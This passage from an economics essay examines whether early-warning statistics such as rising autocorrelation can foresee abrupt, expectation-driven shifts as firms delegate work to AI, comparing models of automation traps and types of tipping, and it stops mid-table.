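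Expectations can move the economy again only if people lose something by waiting. Adserà and Ray note that they do in Krugman's model, because moving becomes more expensive when many people move at once. They also apply the argument to new technology. If adoption gets cheaper as more firms adopt, every firm waits for the others. Adserà and Ray suggest this may be why companies gave away early internet browsers and charged for them later.

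Whether a firm should wait before delegating work to AI seems to me to depend on the task. There is a good case for waiting, because tools usually get cheaper and easier to use, and late adopters can learn from other firms' mistakes. But a firm may have few chances to reorganise, such as when a long contract ends or a manager leaves. If it misses one, it may have to wait years for the next, even if the price of the tools has fallen. Expectations are most likely to matter where such chances are rare or where early adopters take something that latecomers cannot get.

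### Continual shocks and a recovery rate that stays constant

In Krugman's and Matsuyama's models, the conditions that determine payoffs never change. Frankel and Pauzner (2000), in *Resolving Indeterminacy in Dynamic Settings*, let these conditions change continually and found that the choice between paths disappears. Their model simplifies Matsuyama's, in that people can switch sectors only at random times, which arrive at an average rate δ. The result resembles the one from global games in which everybody decides at once, but here people are uncertain about the future and can all see the present state of the economy.

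They explain the reasoning with an example in which manufacturing needs oil, and at $1,000 a barrel everybody would leave it for cottage production whatever the others did. At $999 people might stay in manufacturing if the price were fixed. But the price moves constantly and could easily reach $1,000 before they get another chance to switch, so they leave at $999 too. Then they also leave at $998, and so on down. The same argument runs upwards from a price so low that everybody would choose manufacturing. The downward argument might stop at $50 and the upward one at $10. Between those prices people join whichever sector is large enough, and the size required depends on the price. On a chart of the oil price against the size of the manufacturing sector, a single line separates the states in which people enter manufacturing from those in which they leave.

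For any sequence of shocks, the economy can follow only one path, even if the shocks are tiny. This result requires shocks that come frequently, persist for a while, and can make either choice the best one regardless of what others do. It also requires people to agree on fine details of the economy and trust one another to do complicated calculations, as Frankel and Pauzner acknowledge. These are strong demands, and real expectations may be less orderly.

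However, even if the result holds exactly, it undermines early-warning statistics that rely on slowing recovery. On one side of the dividing line, everybody outside the sector joins at the first chance, so its share *L* grows at the rate δ(1 − L). On the other side, everybody in the sector leaves at the first chance, so *L* falls at the rate δL. If nearly everybody is in the sector and an accident drives a few people out, the gap 1 − L closes at the constant rate δ, however close the dividing line is. Frankel and Pauzner did not draw this conclusion, but it follows directly from their equations.

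An adapted version of the delegation example shows how little the statistics would reveal. Let *x* again be the share of firms that delegate, and suppose delegating gives every firm an advantage proportional to x − c. As before, δ is 0.5 a year, and firms discount future profits at 10 per cent a year (r = 0.1). For small shocks, Frankel and Pauzner's formula puts the dividing line at c = (δ + rx)/(2δ + r). The table starts with an industry in which almost no firms delegate and follows it as *c* falls.

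| Threshold c | Share of firms that would have to delegate by accident before the rest followed | Recovery rate | Quarterly autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 94 per cent | 0.5 a year | 0.88 |
| 0.50 | 50 per cent | 0.5 a year | 0.88 |
| 0.46 | 6 per cent | 0.5 a year | 0.88 |
| below 0.455 | none: all firms delegate at their next chance | no return | – |

If *c* fell by 0.02 a year, the industry would go from the first row to the third in four years, and the safe distance would almost disappear. Neither the autocorrelation nor the variance would rise, provided the accidents stayed the same size. An observer could still calculate the safe distance from firms' costs and profits, as with the bank in Diamond and Dybvig's model.

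The recovery rate stays constant because all firms are identical and face an all-or-nothing choice. Even if these firms ignored the future and compared only current profits, small disturbances would still die away at the rate δ, though the dividing line would lie elsewhere. In the first version of the delegation example, the firms differed, and each small disturbance changed the choices of some nearly indifferent firms. Real firms differ too, so some slowing down might return.

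### A local economy that could keep its staff or automate

The models so far offer little explanation of why one firm's delegation would make delegation profitable for others. One proposal starts from the big push, an old idea in development economics. Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1988), in *Industrialization and the Big Push*, explored how industries could modernise profitably together even though none could break even alone. Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, apply this idea to law firms, design studios and other local businesses that already use generative AI. Each firm can keep a full team of specialists who work with the AI, or automate by delegating a share *d* of the team's work. The specialists' wages support sales at other local firms, while AI fees go to a supplier elsewhere.

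Let *M* be a firm's sales and *W* the payroll of a full team. The yearly profits are

keeping the team: b₁M − W

automating: b₂M − (1 − d)W

where b₁ and b₂ are the shares of each dollar of sales that remain after paying for AI. Banerjee and Wang assume that b₁ is larger. Clients pay more for each job that a team has worked on, so AI fees take up less of the price. A team therefore earns more on each sale but costs the same in good years and bad. It pays when (b₁ − b₂)M is greater than dW, that is, when the local market is big enough.

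Suppose a full team costs 100, automating saves 75 of this, b₁ = 0.9 and b₂ = 0.5. Clients from outside the region spend 160 at each firm, and local workers spend 40 per cent of their wages at local firms. The owners live elsewhere. Each firm then sells 200 if all firms keep their teams and 170 if all automate.

| One firm's choice | Profit if the others keep their teams | Profit if the others automate |
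|---|---|---|
| Keep the team | 180 − 100 = 80 | 153 − 100 = 53 |
| Automate | 100 − 25 = 75 | 85 − 25 = 60 |

Both outcomes are equilibria. Every firm earns 80 in one and 60 in the other, but in the automated economy a firm would lose 7 if it were the only one to rebuild its team.

Banerjee and Wang check two forces that might remove the worse outcome, flexible wages and local ownership. If automation pushes wages down, teams become cheaper, but workers also spend less. Flexible wages narrow the range of conditions in which both equilibria exist, but both still exist if labour supply responds strongly enough to the wage. Local ownership does not remove the worse outcome either. Resident owners spend part of the saved payroll locally, but the AI fees still leave the region, and under some conditions local ownership widens the range in which both equilibria exist.

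To see how the economy could get from one equilibrium to the other, they give firms random chances to reorganise, at an average rate ρ. Let *h* be the share of firms that still have teams, and h\* the share at which both choices earn the same, which is 0.58 in the example. If switching costs nothing, expectations alone decide the direction for any *h* between

h\* − ρ(1 − h\*)/(r + ρ) and h\* + ρh\*/(r + ρ),

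as long as these limits lie between 0 and 1. With a chance every two years and a discount rate of 10 per cent, the range in the example runs from 0.24 all the way to 1. An economy in which every firm has a team could therefore automate completely because everyone expected it to. Below 0.24, no amount of optimism would bring the teams back. If firms could reorganise only once in 20 years on average, the range would shrink to between 0.44 and 0.78. It does not disappear as Krugman's overlap does, because a firm with few chances to change also has to live longer with each choice.

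Switching costs further narrow the range in which expectations can move the economy. If automating required a one-off expense of 20, a fifth of a year's payroll, and firms had a chance to switch every two years, expectations could start the shift to automation only after about 24 per cent of firms had already automated. This is one reason to think that even a belief-driven change would often need better or cheaper AI first.

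Banerjee and Wang also add continual public shocks and use Frankel and Pauzner's result to find which equilibrium firms would choose. When chances to reorganise are very frequent and the shock is at zero, firms keep their teams if h\* is below one half and automate if it is above. In the example, they would therefore automate, although all would be better off with teams. If automated firms kept 49 cents of each dollar of sales instead of 50, h\* would be 0.43 and firms would keep their teams. A tiny improvement in AI can thus switch the whole economy from teams to automation. Small disturbances would die away at the constant rate ρ until the switch, so there would be no warning of it in the statistics.

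### How much rests on the assumptions

The paper is theoretical and does not estimate these quantities for real firms. Its most questionable condition concerns AI fees. At sales of 200, an automated firm in the example pays 100 for AI and a firm with a team pays 20. The extra 80 must be close to the 75 of payroll that automation saves, because two equilibria exist only if the extra fees exceed the saved payroll in the larger market and fall short of it in the smaller one. If AI fees are small compared with the wages they replace, automating is more profitable in both markets. In the model, cheaper AI doesn't reduce fees as a share of sales, because rivals who sell unaided AI output at cost lower their prices in step. This pricing assumption may be true of simple translation work, but it is harder to believe of a law firm.

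The range can also be narrow. With the other numbers unchanged, both equilibria exist only while automated firms keep between 46 and 52.5 cents of each dollar of sales. If AI improved steadily, the amount firms keep could pass through that range quickly, and outside it beliefs would make no difference.

Displaced workers may also find other jobs. In the example, if they quickly replaced more than 58 per cent of their lost earnings and kept spending locally, only the equilibrium with teams would remain. Banerjee and Wang show that differences between firms also matter. When firms differ, two equilibria can exist only if enough firms are close to indifferent that one firm's choice leads at least one more to follow. The requirement that *k* exceed 4 in the delegation example is the same kind of condition.

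Some firms may automate even when their market is large, because AI working alone earns them more. Their layoffs shrink the market for everyone else. Banerjee and Wang note that other firms can then automate defensively, even though the technical case for automation is weaker there.

### A transfer between firms

The proposed remedy is a payment from automated firms to firms with teams. If the scheme is meant to favor firms with teams by *s*, each automated firm pays h × s and each firm with a team receives (1 − h) × s, where *h* is the share of firms with teams. The payments balance, so the scheme needs no public money, and they stop once all firms have teams again. The best value of *s* equals the income that one more team creates at other local firms. In the example, this is 21 when half the firms have teams, so each automated firm would pay 10.5 and each firm with a team would receive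 10.5.

California and China do something similar for electric cars. They require carmakers to earn credits by selling electric vehicles or to buy credits from competitors, and Chinese carmakers paid one another 10.9 billion yuan for credits in 2021. But a regulator can count electric cars much more easily than it can tell which firms have let AI take over a team's work.

Rebuilding is not always worth the cost of recruiting and training. If too few teams are left, it may be better to let firms finish automating. Banerjee and Wang calculate a share of surviving teams above which firms should rebuild at every opportunity and a lower one below which they should all automate, sometimes with a range in between where it is best to leave things as they are. These calculations count workers and the owners of local firms but exclude the AI supplier, so a national government with a large AI industry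 might weigh the costs differently. The transfer also does not always settle what people expect, and where two paths remain possible, the government would have to convince firms that the others will follow the better one.

### When automating pays whatever others do

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, begin with the same loss of demand but reach an outcome in which beliefs play no part. Their model has *N* identical firms in one industry. Automating a task saves a firm *s*, the wage minus the cost of AI (here *s* no longer stands for the transfer). It also reduces the industry's sales by ℓ because the displaced worker spends less. Since the firms share the market equally, the firm itself loses only ℓ/N. If it automates a share *a* of its tasks, its profit per task position changes by

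a(s − ℓ/N) − ka²/2 − (ℓ/N) × (the sum of the other firms' shares),

where *k* measures how much harder each further task is to integrate. The other firms' choices appear only in the last term, which the firm cannot influence. Its best choice is therefore a = (s − ℓ/N)/k whatever it expects the others to do. If the firms could make a binding agreement, they would choose (s − ℓ)/k.

Suppose that AI costs 30 per cent of the wage, that displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their income, and that workers spend half of their income on the industry's products. As a share of the wage, *s* is 0.7 and ℓ is 0.35. With seven firms and k = 1, each firm automates 65 per cent of its tasks, although they would all earn higher profits if each automated 35 per cent. A promise by the other firms to automate less would not change any firm's decision.

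The models differ because automating a task in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model saves the same amount whether sales are good or bad, whereas a team in Banerjee and Wang's is a fixed cost that only a large market can cover. Each firm's best choice in Banerjee and Wang's model therefore depends on what the others do. The two models also call for different remedies. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on each automated task, equal to ℓ(1 − 1/N), or 0.3 of the wage in the example. The tax has to stay for as long as displaced workers lose income, although it could shrink if its revenue funded successful retraining. Temporary support would have no lasting effect in their model.

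As long as integration is costly, this model also has no tipping point, and automation rises smoothly as AI gets cheaper. If integration cost nothing, all firms would automate everything as soon as *s* exceeded ℓ/N. That change would be sudden, but anyone who knew the costs could predict it, much as in Krugman's older model of a currency attack.

### Telling the two apart

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits that coincide with mass layoffs, since technology that cuts costs normally raises profits. Finding this pattern would be evidence that automation destroys demand, but it would not distinguish between the two models, because Banerjee and Wang also predict lower profits after everyone has automated.

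A better test would use places where local demand fell for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the closure of a large factory. If Banerjee and Wang are right, service firms there should replace more of their staff with AI than similar firms elsewhere that face the same wages and AI prices. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's formula implies no difference. Because firms cut staff in slumps anyway, researchers would have to check that AI had taken over the work and that firms did not rebuild their teams when demand recovered. Comparing industries would also help, because Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect more automation where many small firms compete than where a few large ones dominate, while the number of competitors plays no role in Banerjee and Wang's model.

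Researchers could check company accounts to see whether AI fees come close to the payroll they replace. If the fees stay far below it, Banerjee and Wang's second equilibrium is unlikely to exist. A subsidy for keeping staff would provide another test when it ended, because teams that could sustain one another would remain, while firms that were always better off automating would go back to it.

The most direct test of the role of beliefs would be how firms respond to other firms' announcements. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would come to the same conclusion within a year. If automating is profitable regardless of what others do, such a statement should influence other firms only through what it reveals about the tools. Local accounting firms that already knew the tools well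 would have no reason to react. If they cut staff anyway, and did so more readily where their clients' employers were likely to follow Block, that would be evidence that expectations about other firms partly drove the cuts.

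## Four causes of sudden change and the warning each gives

Suppose an industry abruptly hands a kind of work to AI, with no slowing down in the statistics beforehand. A change in expectations could explain it, but so could a large shock, or conditions that changed faster than people could adapt. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) names three causes of abrupt change in the climate: a stable state that disappears, random shocks, and change that is too fast. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) lists seven types of tipping. Neither list includes switching driven by expectations, presumably because lakes and ice sheets have none. To tell whether beliefs caused a transition, we need to know what the other causes would have looked like.

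### A stable state that disappears

Climate scientists call the jump at a fold bifurcation-induced tipping, and they designed the early-warning statistics for it. But in systems with several variables, the warning can fail even at a fold. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found simple ecological models in which the usual signals do not appear before a collapse. The slowing affects one combination of variables, and an observer who measures something else can miss it. For example, the number of firms that use AI might recover from disturbances as quickly as before, while the number of people who can still do the work recovers more and more slowly. According to *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026), the signals in such systems may also appear only very close to the fold, by which time a random shock may already have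 pushed the system over.

Warning signs can also appear when no transition is near. *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (Chekroun and Lucarini, 2026) describes a two-variable model whose underlying recovery rates never change. As one parameter drifts, disturbances in one variable feed more strongly into the other before they die away. The variance rises about a thousandfold and the lag-1 autocorrelation reaches 0.9997, although the model is not near a tipping point. Other systems recover faster as a transition approaches. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) attributes this to changes that narrow the range of safe states instead of weakening the pull back to the stable one.

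### A push by random shocks

A run of shocks can carry a system past the unstable state while the stable one is still there. This is noise-induced tipping. One can picture the system as a ball in a valley, with the unstable state at the top of the hill beside it. If the shocks are weak compared with the hill, Kramers' formula gives the average wait before the ball goes over:

τ = C exp(ΔU/D),

where ΔU is the height of the hill, D is the strength of the noise, and C depends on how sharply the valley floor and the hilltop curve. For the equation dx/dt = x² − μ, with a stable state at −√μ and an unstable one at √μ, the height is (4/3)μ^(3/2) and C is π/√μ. Ritchie and Sieber (2015), in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*, use the case μ = 1, where the two values are 4/3 and π.

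The recovery rate is 2√μ, so it is 2 when μ = 1, whatever the noise level D. The average wait for a jump, however, is about 2,500 time units when D = 0.2 and about 1.9 million when D = 0.1. The recovery rate depends only on the shape of the valley floor, while the wait depends on the whole climb out of the valley and on the size of the shocks. A jump can therefore happen without any fall in the recovery rate, if enough shocks happen to push in the same direction. Such a run of shocks is no more likely after a long quiet period than after a short one.

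Conditions may also drift while shocks continue. If D is 0.1 and μ falls from 1 to 0.5, the recovery rate drops by 29 per cent, from 2 to 1.41, but the average wait for a jump drops from 1.9 million time units to about 500. Chekroun and Lucarini stress that, near a fold, the recovery rate shrinks with the square root of the remaining distance, whereas the barrier shrinks with that distance to the power 3/2. A noisy system may well jump while the slowing is still modest.

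A single shock can cause a sudden change if it is large enough. Hastings and colleagues add that several smaller shocks can do the same if they arrive faster than the system recovers. The earlier record may give no warning of either. If ordinary shocks grow, the variance rises but the autocorrelation does not, which is one reason to look at both.

Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, tests whether the variance follows the accelerating curve expected near a tipping point or a straight line. This helps distinguish an approaching fold from growing shocks. In 100 simulated approaches to a fold, the method gave an alarm every time, but its estimates of the fold's location varied considerably.

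### Conditions that change too fast

A profession might keep up if AI took over a few of its tasks each year, because its members could retrain, but collapse if AI took over the same tasks within one year. Even then, there might be a stable state at every point that the profession could have reached with more time. Failing to keep up with a moving stable state is called rate-induced tipping.

Ashwin and colleagues illustrate it with the equation

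dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ,

in which λ stands for outside conditions and rises at a steady rate *r*. For any fixed λ, there is a stable state at −λ − √μ and an unstable one at −λ + √μ. The distance between them is always 2√μ, and so is the recovery rate. As λ rises, both states move downwards at speed *r* and *x* has to follow.

To see whether it can, measure the position relative to the moving states with y = x + λ. Then

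dy/dt = y² − (μ − r).

This is the equation from the previous example with μ − r in place of μ. If *r* is below μ, *x* follows the stable state at a constant lag of √μ − √(μ − r). With μ = 1, the lag is 0.29 at r = 0.5 and 0.68 at r = 0.9. If *r* exceeds μ, *x* never settles at a constant lag. At r = 1.1, a system that starts in the stable state takes about nine time units to diverge to infinity.

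The rate at which small disturbances die away depends on whether λ is moving. If λ stopped, they would die away at the rate 2√μ, however close to tipping the moving system had been. While λ is moving, they die away around the lagging position at the slower rate 2√(μ − r), which for μ = 1 is 1.41 at r = 0.5 and 0.63 at r = 0.9. The warning statistics therefore rise if the pace of change, r, increases gradually towards μ, but if r jumps from zero to 1.1, the record before the jump contains no warning.

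Ritchie and Sieber studied a case in between, in which λ speeds up, slows down and stops. They set the speed at 94 per cent of the critical value and added noise, and about 36 per cent of runs tipped. When λ was moving fastest, the autocorrelation had only just begun to rise, and the variance rose later. Tipping was most likely about 1.5 time units after that moment, so the statistics gave only a little warning. Ritchie and Sieber also calculated these statistics across all possible runs at each instant, but a real observer has only one run.

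More recent work suggests watching the lag itself. *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) simulated systems under rapid change and found that variance and autocorrelation rose both in runs that tipped and in runs that did not. The paper's own indicator, which accounts for the changing outside conditions, separated the two groups better. But it requires a record of those conditions, which for delegation would mean tracking prices and capabilities as well as adoption.

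Lagging behind a moving stable state does not always bring a system closer to tipping. In the basic delegation example, where firms respond to the current count, a rapid fall in the threshold *c* leaves adoption below its low stable state and so further from the unstable state above it. The speed of AI improvement alone could not tip that industry to high delegation.

### A switch in expectations before the fold

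The delegation example needs one change to let firms look ahead. Let *A* be the average share of firms that a reconsidering firm expects to delegate until its own next chance to choose. If firms do not discount the future and their forecasts are correct, then

dx/dt = δ[Λ(k(A − c)) − x]

dA/dt = δ(A − x).

The second equation follows from the meaning of *A*. If *A*, the average over the coming period, is higher than the present share *x*, it must rise as the low present values drop out of it. When nothing changes, *A* equals *x*, so the resting points are the same as before and the fold is still at c = 0.431.

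Like *q* in Krugman's model, *A* can jump when beliefs change, and the jump is self-fulfilling only if the path that follows leads to the high state. One can check this with the quantity

E = ln(1 + e^(k(A − c)))/k − xA + x²/2,

which stays constant along any path that obeys the two equations. A path can reach the high state only if it starts with the high state's value of E. From the low state, such a start exists only when E is greater at the high state than at the low one. The two values are equal at c = 0.5. As soon as *c* falls below that, a self-fulfilling path from low to high delegation opens. The path from high to low closes at the same point, so correct expectations could then carry the industry up but could not bring it back.

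Hofbauer and Sorger proved a similar result for a class of two-player games, using a model by Matsui and Matsuyama. When players discount the future only slightly, exactly one state has two properties: a change in expectations can bring players to it from any starting point, and no change in expectations can move them away from it.

At c = 0.48, 8.6 per cent of firms delegate in the low state. A numerical solution shows that *A* has to jump from 8.6 to 31 per cent. After the jump, about 27 per cent of the firms that reconsider choose to delegate. These are the firms that need the fewest others to delegate, since the median firm still needs 48 per cent. As they move, the forecast for the following years rises and others join. Adoption passes the unstable state, 44 per cent, after about 2.9 years, and half of all firms delegate after 3.3. The belief was correct throughout, and the technology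 and its price stayed the same. The belief that nothing would change would also have been correct, so the model does not determine whether or when the switch happens.

To find the recovery rate, suppose an accident moves adoption by a small amount *u* away from the low state and the disturbance then shrinks at a rate ρ. The second equation makes the change in *A* equal to uδ/(δ + ρ), since firms know that the disturbance will fade. Putting this into the first equation gives ρ² = δ²[1 − kx(1 − x)], so the recovery rate is

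ρ = δ√(1 − kx(1 − x)).

If firms watch only the current count, the recovery rate is δ[1 − kx(1 − x)], without the square root. At c = 0.48, foresight raises the rate from 0.53δ to 0.73δ.

| Threshold c | Adoption x | Recovery rate if firms watch the current count | Recovery rate if firms forecast correctly | Quarterly autocorrelation if firms forecast correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.541 | 0.05 | 0.36 a year | 0.42 a year | 0.900 |
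| 0.500 (path opens) | 0.07 | 0.30 a year | 0.39 a year | 0.907 |
| 0.480 | 0.09 | 0.26 a year | 0.36 a year | 0.913 |
| 0.439 | 0.15 | 0.12 a year | 0.24 a year | 0.941 |
| 0.431 (fold) | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |

Between the first row and the point where a switch becomes possible, the autocorrelation rises by less than 0.008. An observer would need roughly 800 years of quarterly readings to reduce the standard error to the size of that rise. The variance would grow by only 9 per cent, and a slight change in the size of the shocks could hide that increase or produce a similar one.

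Some slowing occurs, and it would become obvious if the industry stayed in the low state all the way to the fold, but the industry can leave that state earlier. Discounting shortens the dangerous stretch a little. If firms discounted future years at 10 per cent, the path would open at a threshold of about 0.48 instead of 0.5, still well before the fold.

### Comparing the evidence for each cause

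| Cause | What changes beforehand | Which statistic responds | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stable state vanishes | Costs or other conditions drift slowly towards a fold | Variance and autocorrelation both rise, if the observer measures the right variable | Recovery from known disturbances slows more than in similar systems that stay put |
| Random shocks push the system over | Possibly nothing | Neither, though variance rises if shocks get bigger | A shock, or a run of them, large enough to cross the unstable state by itself |
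| Conditions change too fast | The pace of change, and then the lag behind the stable state | The lag; variance and autocorrelation may rise late, or without any tipping | The same total change, made slowly elsewhere, causes no jump |
| Expectations switch | What people believe others will do | Surveys or prices that reveal those beliefs; variance and autocorrelation hardly move | Beliefs change first and actions follow, while costs and capabilities stay the same |

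Real transitions will often fit more than one row. The most obvious case is news about what other firms are doing, which can be both a shock and a signal. Suppose a group that owns 15 per cent of an industry's firms announces that all of them will now delegate. At c = 0.541, this takes adoption from 5 to 20 per cent. If firms watched only the current count, adoption would fall back, since the unstable state is at 63 per cent. If the rest of the industry follows anyway, the direct effect of the group's adoption cannot explain it, and the announcement must have changed what firms expected. At c = 0.439, the same decision takes adoption from 15 to 30 per cent, just past the unstable state at 29, and the industry would tip even if no firm changed its expectations. A researcher could separate the two effects by comparing publicised changes with equally large ones made quietly. If competitors respond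 mainly to the publicised changes, expectations matter.

Drifting fundamentals can also make a belief switch possible. If *c* falls steadily from 0.541 and the industry switches at 0.48, cheaper AI and changed beliefs are both necessary. No self-fulfilling path led upwards at the old price, and without the new belief the industry would not have switched until *c* reached the fold. How much the belief matters depends on how *c* would have changed after the switch. At a fall of 0.02 a year, *c* takes about three and a half years to go from 0.5 to the fold, so expectations could bring the switch forward by at most that long. If progress had stalled at 0.48, the switch would never have happened without the new belief. The calculation treats *c* as fixed while firms plan, but firms that could see it falling towards the fold would have a further reason to expect others to move.

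Hastings and colleagues note that when disturbances last a long time, no strict boundary separates tipping caused by shocks (noise-induced) from tipping caused by how fast conditions change (rate-induced). A three-year recession could count as either a shock or a change in conditions. Noise also lowers the rate of change needed to tip a system, so the two causes often act together.

Finally, the jump may come long after its cause. In the version of the example where firms watch the current count, the low stable state no longer exists at *c* = 0.42, but near 21 per cent, adoption would rise by only about half a percentage point a year, which an observer could easily mistake for stability. The delay leaves time to act, because adoption would return to the low state if *c* rose back above the fold soon enough. Hastings and colleagues make the same point about coral reefs that have passed a tipping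 point but have not yet collapsed.

### The danger of studying only collapses

Collecting systems that collapsed and checking whether a warning signal came first is a misleading way to test the signal. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) explains why, taking its name from a mistake in criminal trials. In a Californian case from 1968, an expert put the chance that a random person would match the culprit's description at less than 1 in 12 million. The mistake is to treat this as the chance that a person who matches is innocent, which could be much higher because several people in a city of millions might match.

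Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a certain size. They kept every parameter constant, so no fold was approaching, but 266 of 1,000 runs collapsed by chance. Variance and autocorrelation rose more often in the data just before these collapses than in the simulations as a whole.

To collapse by chance, a population has to take many steps downwards in quick succession, or the pull of the stable state would bring it back. Successive values on the way down are similar, which raises the autocorrelation, and they lie far from the average, which raises the variance. If the decline takes up enough of the period under study, these increases look like critical slowing down, although the recovery rate never changed. A researcher who had only the collapsed runs would wrongly conclude that the signal works and that a fold caused the collapses.

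A real signal can be nearly useless if it also appears often in systems that don't tip. Suppose the statistics rise before 80 per cent of transitions but also in 40 per cent of industries where nothing happens. If 5 industries out of 100 are about to tip, the statistics will rise in 4 of those 5 and in 38 of the other 95, so fewer than one alarm in ten will be right. A study of only the 5 that tipped would report a success rate of 80 per cent. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) therefore recommends showing what share of transitions a signal detects at each false-alarm rate.

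Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, compared five honeybee hives that collapsed after a mite infestation with five treated hives that survived. The variance and autocorrelation of hive temperature often rose before the collapses, as theory predicts. But in daily readings, variance scored only 0.32 and autocorrelation 0.48 at separating the two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Average temperature did slightly better, at 0.57. Ten hives are too few for precise scores, but Proverbio and colleagues also simulated colonies that did slow down before collapse. A year of simulated data never gave a lasting, statistically significant signal, and in much longer records the signal took about 1,600 days to appear.

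The same error can make social change seem to come without slowing down first. People remember Silicon Valley Bank partly because it collapsed suddenly. A collection of famous surprises will contain few transitions that gave clear warning, because people saw those coming and may have prevented some of them. A fair test for delegation would choose the industries and statistics in advance, then follow every industry, whether it changed abruptly, gradually or not at all.

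## Mixed and imperfect forecasting, which can bring slowing down back

When every firm in the delegation example forecast adoption correctly, the recovery rate barely changed before a switch became possible. That result depends on firms looking years ahead and trusting the others to forecast correctly too. If some firms instead go by what they see around them, some of the slowing down returns. The argument that social transitions may give no warning therefore depends partly on how people forecast.

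### Choosing between forecasting rules

Brock and Hommes (1997), in *A Rational Route to Randomness*, let people choose a forecasting method by how well it has lately paid. Their main example is a market for a crop that takes one season to grow, so farmers have to guess next season's price before they plant. A farmer can pay a fee *C* for a perfect forecast or assume, for free, that last season's price will hold. The share of farmers who use method *j* is

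n_j = exp(βU_j) / Σ exp(βU_i),

where U_j is the recent profit from method *j* after its cost, and the sum runs over all the methods. The parameter β, called the intensity of choice, measures how strongly people respond to differences in profit. If β is zero, they divide evenly between the methods. If it is very large, nearly everybody uses whichever method did best last time.

When the price is steady, both methods give the same forecast, so the fee is wasted and only a share 1/(1 + e^(βC)) of farmers pay it. That share falls as β rises, and the market becomes less stable. Hommes (2005), in *Heterogeneous Agent Models*, gives an example with *C* = 1 in which supply responds 2.7 times as strongly to the expected price as demand does to the actual one. Each season, a small deviation from the steady price changes sign and shrinks to 57 per cent of its previous size at β = 0, but only to 78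 per cent at β = 0.4. It stops shrinking when β reaches a value just below 0.8.

Stability disappears gradually here, as the theory of early warnings requires. But a high price leads to a large crop and then a low price, so the lag-1 autocorrelation falls from −0.57 towards −1. Someone watching for the autocorrelation to rise would miss the warning, although the variance would rise as usual.

Delegation is more like their 1998 model of a financial market, in which a higher expected price raises demand and so the price. Some traders pay *C* for research and expect the price to return to its fundamental value, which depends on future dividends. Trend followers pay nothing and expect the next deviation from that value to be *g* times the last one. Near the fundamental value, each deviation is ng/(1 + r) times the last one, where *n* is the share of trend followers and *r* the interest rate.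 With g = 1.2, r = 0.1 and C = 1, this ratio is 0.80 at β = 1 and 0.96 at β = 2, and reaches 1 at about β = 2.4.

In this market the autocorrelation does rise towards 1. The change that follows is small at first, because two new stable prices appear just above and below the old one and move apart as β increases further, which is called a pitchfork bifurcation. Someone watching the statistics would get a proper warning, but the change might not matter much for some time.

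### House prices in the United States and the Netherlands

The argument about self-fulfilment seems to have first appeared in a draft that became a journal article eight years later. In that article, *Identifying booms and busts in house prices under heterogeneous expectations*, Bolt, Demertzis and colleagues (2019) fitted a switching model to quarterly house prices in eight countries up to 2017. All buyers in the model agree on a fundamental price, which depends on rents and interest rates. One group expects the gap between actual and fundamental prices to close, while the other expects it to widen.

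| | United States | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Next gap as a multiple of the last known one, according to the first group | 0.887 | 0.956 |
| The same, according to the second group | 1.096 | 1.089 |
| Quarterly multiplier on a small gap (standard error) | 0.982 (0.011) | 1.006 (0.007) |

The last row applies when the two groups are equally large, as they are when prices equal fundamentals. A multiplier below 1 means that a small gap closes. The American market was just stable and the Dutch one just unstable, but neither estimate is clearly different from 1. When Bolt and colleagues assumed a small risk premium for owning a home, the Dutch multiplier fell to 0.994, making that market stable too.

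Under the American estimate, a small gap would take about nine years to shrink by half. The gap is so persistent in ordinary times that its autocorrelation can hardly rise before a crisis. Slowing down may always be present in such a market, which would make it useless as a warning.

Bolt and colleagues suggest watching the multiplier implied by the current mix of forecasts, which they call market sentiment. When it exceeds 1, the gap is growing. It exceeded 1 in the United States from 2004 to 2007 and again in the last few years of the data. They acknowledge that this can identify a bubble but not when it will end. They estimated the model on the full record, so an observer in 2004 would have had less data.

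For the United States, the model also implies a corridor around the fundamental price, outside which prices move further and further from it. The corridor narrows as mortgage rates fall. Its width, like the number of withdrawals a bank can withstand, could be a more useful measure than the speed of recovery. But the Dutch estimates imply a milder change, with new stable prices on either side of the fundamental price, and the US estimates are too imprecise to rule out the same for the United States.

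The estimates of β are too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so they provide little evidence about how readily people switch between the two rules.

### An industry in which only some firms look ahead

In the delegation example, let a share φ of firms go by current adoption *x*. The rest respond to *A*, the average adoption they expect until their next chance to choose, and their forecasts are correct. Then

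dx/dt = δ[φΛ(k(x − c)) + (1 − φ)Λ(k(A − c)) − x],

while the equation for *A* stays the same.

Let s = kx(1 − x), which measures how strongly firms follow one another near the low stable state. The same steps as for fully forward-looking firms now give ρ² + φsδρ − δ²(1 − s) = 0 for the recovery rate ρ, and so

ρ = δ[√(φ²s² + 4(1 − s)) − φs]/2.

This reduces to the earlier formulas when all firms look ahead (φ = 0) or all watch the current count (φ = 1).

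Firms that watch the count also make a self-fulfilling switch harder. They ignore a forecast until adoption has risen, so the other firms have less reason to move early. A numerical solution shows how far the threshold *c* must fall before a path from low to high delegation becomes possible.

| Share of firms that watch the count | Recovery rate at c = 0.541 | Recovery rate at c = 0.439 | Threshold at which a switch becomes possible | Recovery rate at that point |
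|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 a year | 0.24 a year | 0.50 | 0.39 a year |
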